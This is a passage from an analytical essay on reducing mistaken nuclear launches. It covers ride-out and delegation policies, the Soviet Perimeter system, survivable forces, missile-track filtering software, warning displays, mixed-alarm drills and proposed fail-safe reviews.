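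Some critics say bombers already provide a response a president can recall. Winnefeld answers that they are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or stay in contact. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, expects "deterrence and assurance problems" to make the military unlikely to adopt the plan. Assurance means convincing allies that the United States would defend them. Dumbacher does not explain the problems, but the obvious worry is that enemies would expect the United States to hesitate. Winnefeld would keep the immediate option for that reason, and would tell enemies that killing the president would not prevent a response.

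Borger gave a similar order under pressure in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, but one volunteer's decision is hardly enough to test the idea.

### Waiting for the first explosions

Blair would go further and remove launch on warning from the president's options. The country would respond only after an attack, using a command system built to survive one. That would almost rule out a launch on a false alarm, though it might be unclear who was responsible for an explosion.

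William Odom, the White House aide who reported on the 1979 false alarms, argued similarly that autumn against the launch-under-attack option, which planners had recently added to the war plan. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom thought that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, and that a rapid launch would hit "empty Soviet silos". The Reagan administration still kept the option, so that Moscow would remain "uncertain".

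A president can already choose to ride out an attack, and Blair's change would take away the option to launch before the warheads land. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams argue in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* that this would make an attack easier to plan. If Russia knew that the silo missiles could not launch quickly, it could fire at them, check by satellite which had survived and fire again. At present it has to send enough warheads to destroy them all at once, without knowing whether the silos will be empty when the warheads arrive.

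That argument applies mainly to de-alerting, or altering missiles so that crews need hours or days to launch them. If crews stayed ready but the president waited for the first explosions, they could still launch the surviving missiles before a second wave arrived. A government can protect itself from its own false alarms without proving to an enemy that it has given up launching on warning. Lowther and Williams think that only de-alerting would prove this for the United States.

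Chambers and colleagues also reject de-alerting, because both sides might race to make their missiles ready again in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike. They also expect de-alerting to make crews less proficient. They considered a secret rule against prompt launch, but thought adversaries would probably find out about it. They would keep the option of prompt launch and make a president less likely to feel forced to use it.

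### Perimeter as a reason to wait

The Soviet Perimeter system may have been a way to let leaders wait. Horowitz and colleagues describe a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors that officers would switch on in a crisis. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period of between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. They could then fire rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos.

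A leader who trusted this arrangement would have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, because an attack that killed the leadership would not prevent retaliation. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a 2009 Wired article reprinted on the blog Isegoria, Yarynich, one of the system's designers, says it exists "to avoid a tragic mistake". This purpose would also explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, because a secret system can still reassure the leaders who know about it, even though it can't deter an enemy.

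Winnefeld concedes that under his plan, a false warning and a loss of contact are enough to cause a mistaken attack. Perimeter guards against this by also requiring a nuclear explosion and a decision by the officers in the bunker. Suppose that after a false alarm there is a 1 in 100 chance that nobody can cancel a delayed order, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion. If these failures are independent and a mistaken attack requires both, the risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The United States could add a similar condition to a delayed order, but there would then be no response if the sensors missed a real explosion.

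The officers in the bunker could also make either error, by refusing to retaliate after a real attack or by launching everything after a single accidental explosion that also cut communications. Nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever waited because of the system. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic it was, and some say that the Soviet Union never put it into service. Its designers also have an incentive to describe it as a safety device.

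### Forces and leaders that can survive a wait

Making weapons and command links harder to destroy reduces M, the loss from responding late. Cutting M to a tenth of its value could raise the threshold for launching from 91 to 99 per cent. Presidents would hesitate more often, but each hesitation during a real attack would do a tenth as much harm. They would also be less likely to launch on a false alarm.

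People who disagree about launch under attack agree mainly that nuclear forces and their command system should be better able to survive an attack. The War on the Rocks article recommends mobile missiles, more deeply buried facilities and bombers on dispersed alert. Chambers and colleagues would prioritise the command system and plan to move bombers and extra submarines out of danger sooner. They call a mobile missile the most straightforward way to make the force much more survivable, but warn that adding one to the current replacement programme could be disruptive and expensive.

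In *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, Ford also proposes better missile defences to make riding out an attack credible without changing alert levels. But an enemy may see defences as preparation for a first strike and look for ways around them. One way is a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it has circled the Earth. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) calculate that such a weapon could fly at 120 kilometres, too low for current American long-range interceptors. It would carry only a third to a half of the missile's usual warhead weight, so other countermeasures might be more attractive.

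The same technology could take away the time to wait. Wright and Fetter estimate that an undisguised orbital attack from Russia could reach Washington in under 20 minutes. Radars might not detect it until minute 15, which would delay confirmation from a second kind of sensor. If Russia disguised the launch as an ordinary satellite launch, the first sign of attack would be the rocket burn that brought the warhead down. In their examples, a warhead whose orbit passed directly over the target would land 1.5 minutes after the burn began if the orbit was low, or 3 minutes after if it was at 400 kilometres.

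Five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, might be enough to attack the main leadership and command sites. A president killed that quickly could not give an order, either immediately or later, so the country would depend on successors or commanders who were already somewhere safe. Wright and Fetter think an enemy would take such a risk only if it believed an American nuclear strike was likely. They also say the United States can take steps to make sure the attack would fail.

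China has a particular reason to want survivable forces. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms, partly because they fear a sudden American strike on their small arsenal. If they expected enough of it to survive such a strike, they could demand better evidence before acting. The United States might then face a Chinese force that is larger or better hidden, but less likely to fire by mistake.

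### More independent evidence

Better evidence is the most direct way to reduce both errors, because it increases d′, the ability to tell attacks from harmless events. Chambers and colleagues see more promise in intelligence about an enemy's preparations than in faster satellites. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice when they departed from it. That ability has since declined, but reviving it could give a president hours or days to prepare. The risk is reading too much into an enemy's movements, which Chambers and colleagues consider manageable if the intelligence prompts planning rather than a launch.

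The Soviet Union's experience suggests that adding more sources does not help much if the people who collect the data know which answer their superiors expect. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program meant to show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that fitted the leaders' fear of an American attack, and the program's results then strengthened that fear.

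The strongest test results come from Northrop Grumman's software for removing false missile tracks. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80 per cent of the false tracks without discarding any real ones. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) says that operational use was due to start in 2025.

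After such a cut, operators would see about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. That could save them a great deal of attention, but how safe the filter is depends on how many real tracks were in the trial. If real and false tracks appeared in their usual proportions, only about 83 were real. Even though the filter discarded none of them, its true loss rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be less than 0.01 per cent.

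If the software's errors were independent, even a 3.5 per cent loss rate would not hide a large attack, because the software would have to discard every missile to hide it. But if it did not recognise a type of missile, it might discard every missile of that type. Operators could guard against this if the display kept discarded tracks in a separate list instead of deleting them.

The trial also concerned missile events, not attacks. Even if the filter correctly reported that a test missile was real, an operator would still have to work out whether the launch was part of an attack. In the disguised attack that Wright and Fetter describe, software could correctly identify a satellite rocket but miss the warhead on top. The fault-finding software that Agahi describes might have helped with the 1980 chip failure, but it would also need to avoid treating damage from an attack as another fault.

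### Software that argues against the alarm

Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would generate arguments that no attack is happening, and quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the present system leaves a decision maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". By searching for other explanations for the warning, the algorithm could make that decision more than a formality.

A strong objection to an alarm is evidence that the alarm is false only if the software is less likely to produce one during a real attack than during a false alarm. Suppose the chance of attack is 50 per cent, and the software finds a strong objection to 80 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real ones. A strong objection should then lower the chance of attack to 11 per cent, and the lack of one should raise it to 82 per cent. If the software also finds equally strong objections to 80 per cent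 of real alarms, the chance should stay at 50 per cent, however convincing the objection sounds.

Sankaran reports no test of this kind. A second program that generated arguments that the attack was real might make the advice more balanced, but a president would then have to judge between the two programs in a few minutes.

### What the screen shows

In 1983, the Soviet system displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues point out that the satellite had actually measured a flash. A screen that displayed "flash" would have been less likely to cause automation bias, but the officer would have had to interpret it. In a real attack, that extra step would take time and add another chance of error.

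A display could partly avoid this problem by showing the measurement next to the software's conclusion. Six minutes after a suspected launch, for example, it might show a flash at a known missile base, a 97 per cent chance that it was a rocket, and a note that radars could not detect it until minute 10. An officer would know not to treat the empty radar screen as evidence of a false alarm. Specific doubts like "only one satellite covers this area" are more useful than a general reminder that the software makes mistakes, because the officer can check them.

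The warning teams rate their confidence as "no", "medium" or "high", which is quick to say over the telephone. But "high" might mean 95 per cent to one person and 99.9 per cent to another, and a president's threshold could fall between the two. A number would be clearer if it came with a statement of what it measured. Software could also report how strongly the sensor data alone pointed to an attack, and leave intelligence officers to say how likely an attack had seemed beforehand. That would make it harder to count the same political tension twice. Few presidents could combine the two figures in their heads, so staff would have to work out the results in advance.

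A number could look more reliable than it is, since nobody can check its calibration on real nuclear attacks. A detailed screen can also overwhelm the person reading it. Chambers and colleagues want a visual display for the president to supplement the conference call, but say that it must work wherever the president is, keep up with events and use sound data. They don't report a trial of such a display.

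### Drills with both kinds of alarm

Training with only false alarms can teach people to doubt every warning, as Tao's experiment with an AI adviser suggests, while training with only attacks can teach them to launch. Crews and leaders therefore need drills that include both, ideally in pairs that look the same until later data arrive. Trainers could then grade people on whether they sought those data and took the reversible steps in the meantime, as well as on whether they guessed right.

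Half the alarms in such a drill might represent real attacks, far more than in any real command centre. Trainers would have to explain this difference, or officers might expect the same proportion at work. Chambers and colleagues suggest that the president's senior advisers could take part in exercises every year, but note that busy officials may attend only one and then rely too heavily on it in a real crisis. An adviser whose only exercise was a false alarm might mistake a real attack for another one.

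Realistic drills can also cause false alarms, as in November 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live displays. Keeping exercise data off the operational system becomes more important as exercises become more convincing.

### Reviews of the whole system

In September 2026, NTI called for a new generation of "fail-safe reviews" in every country with nuclear weapons. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will behave largely as they designed it. The people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would need both groups.

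Williams's case for looking beyond the launch decision is strong, because AI can influence an alarm through intelligence, cyber defence or planning software, which rules on launch authority don't cover. But NTI says the reviews are meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, and a warning system that dismissed every alarm would do very well by that standard. To cover under-reaction, reviewers would also have to send simulated attacks through the whole chain, from the satellite data to the president's briefing, and record how many reached the president, how late they arrived and how many people doubted them on the way.
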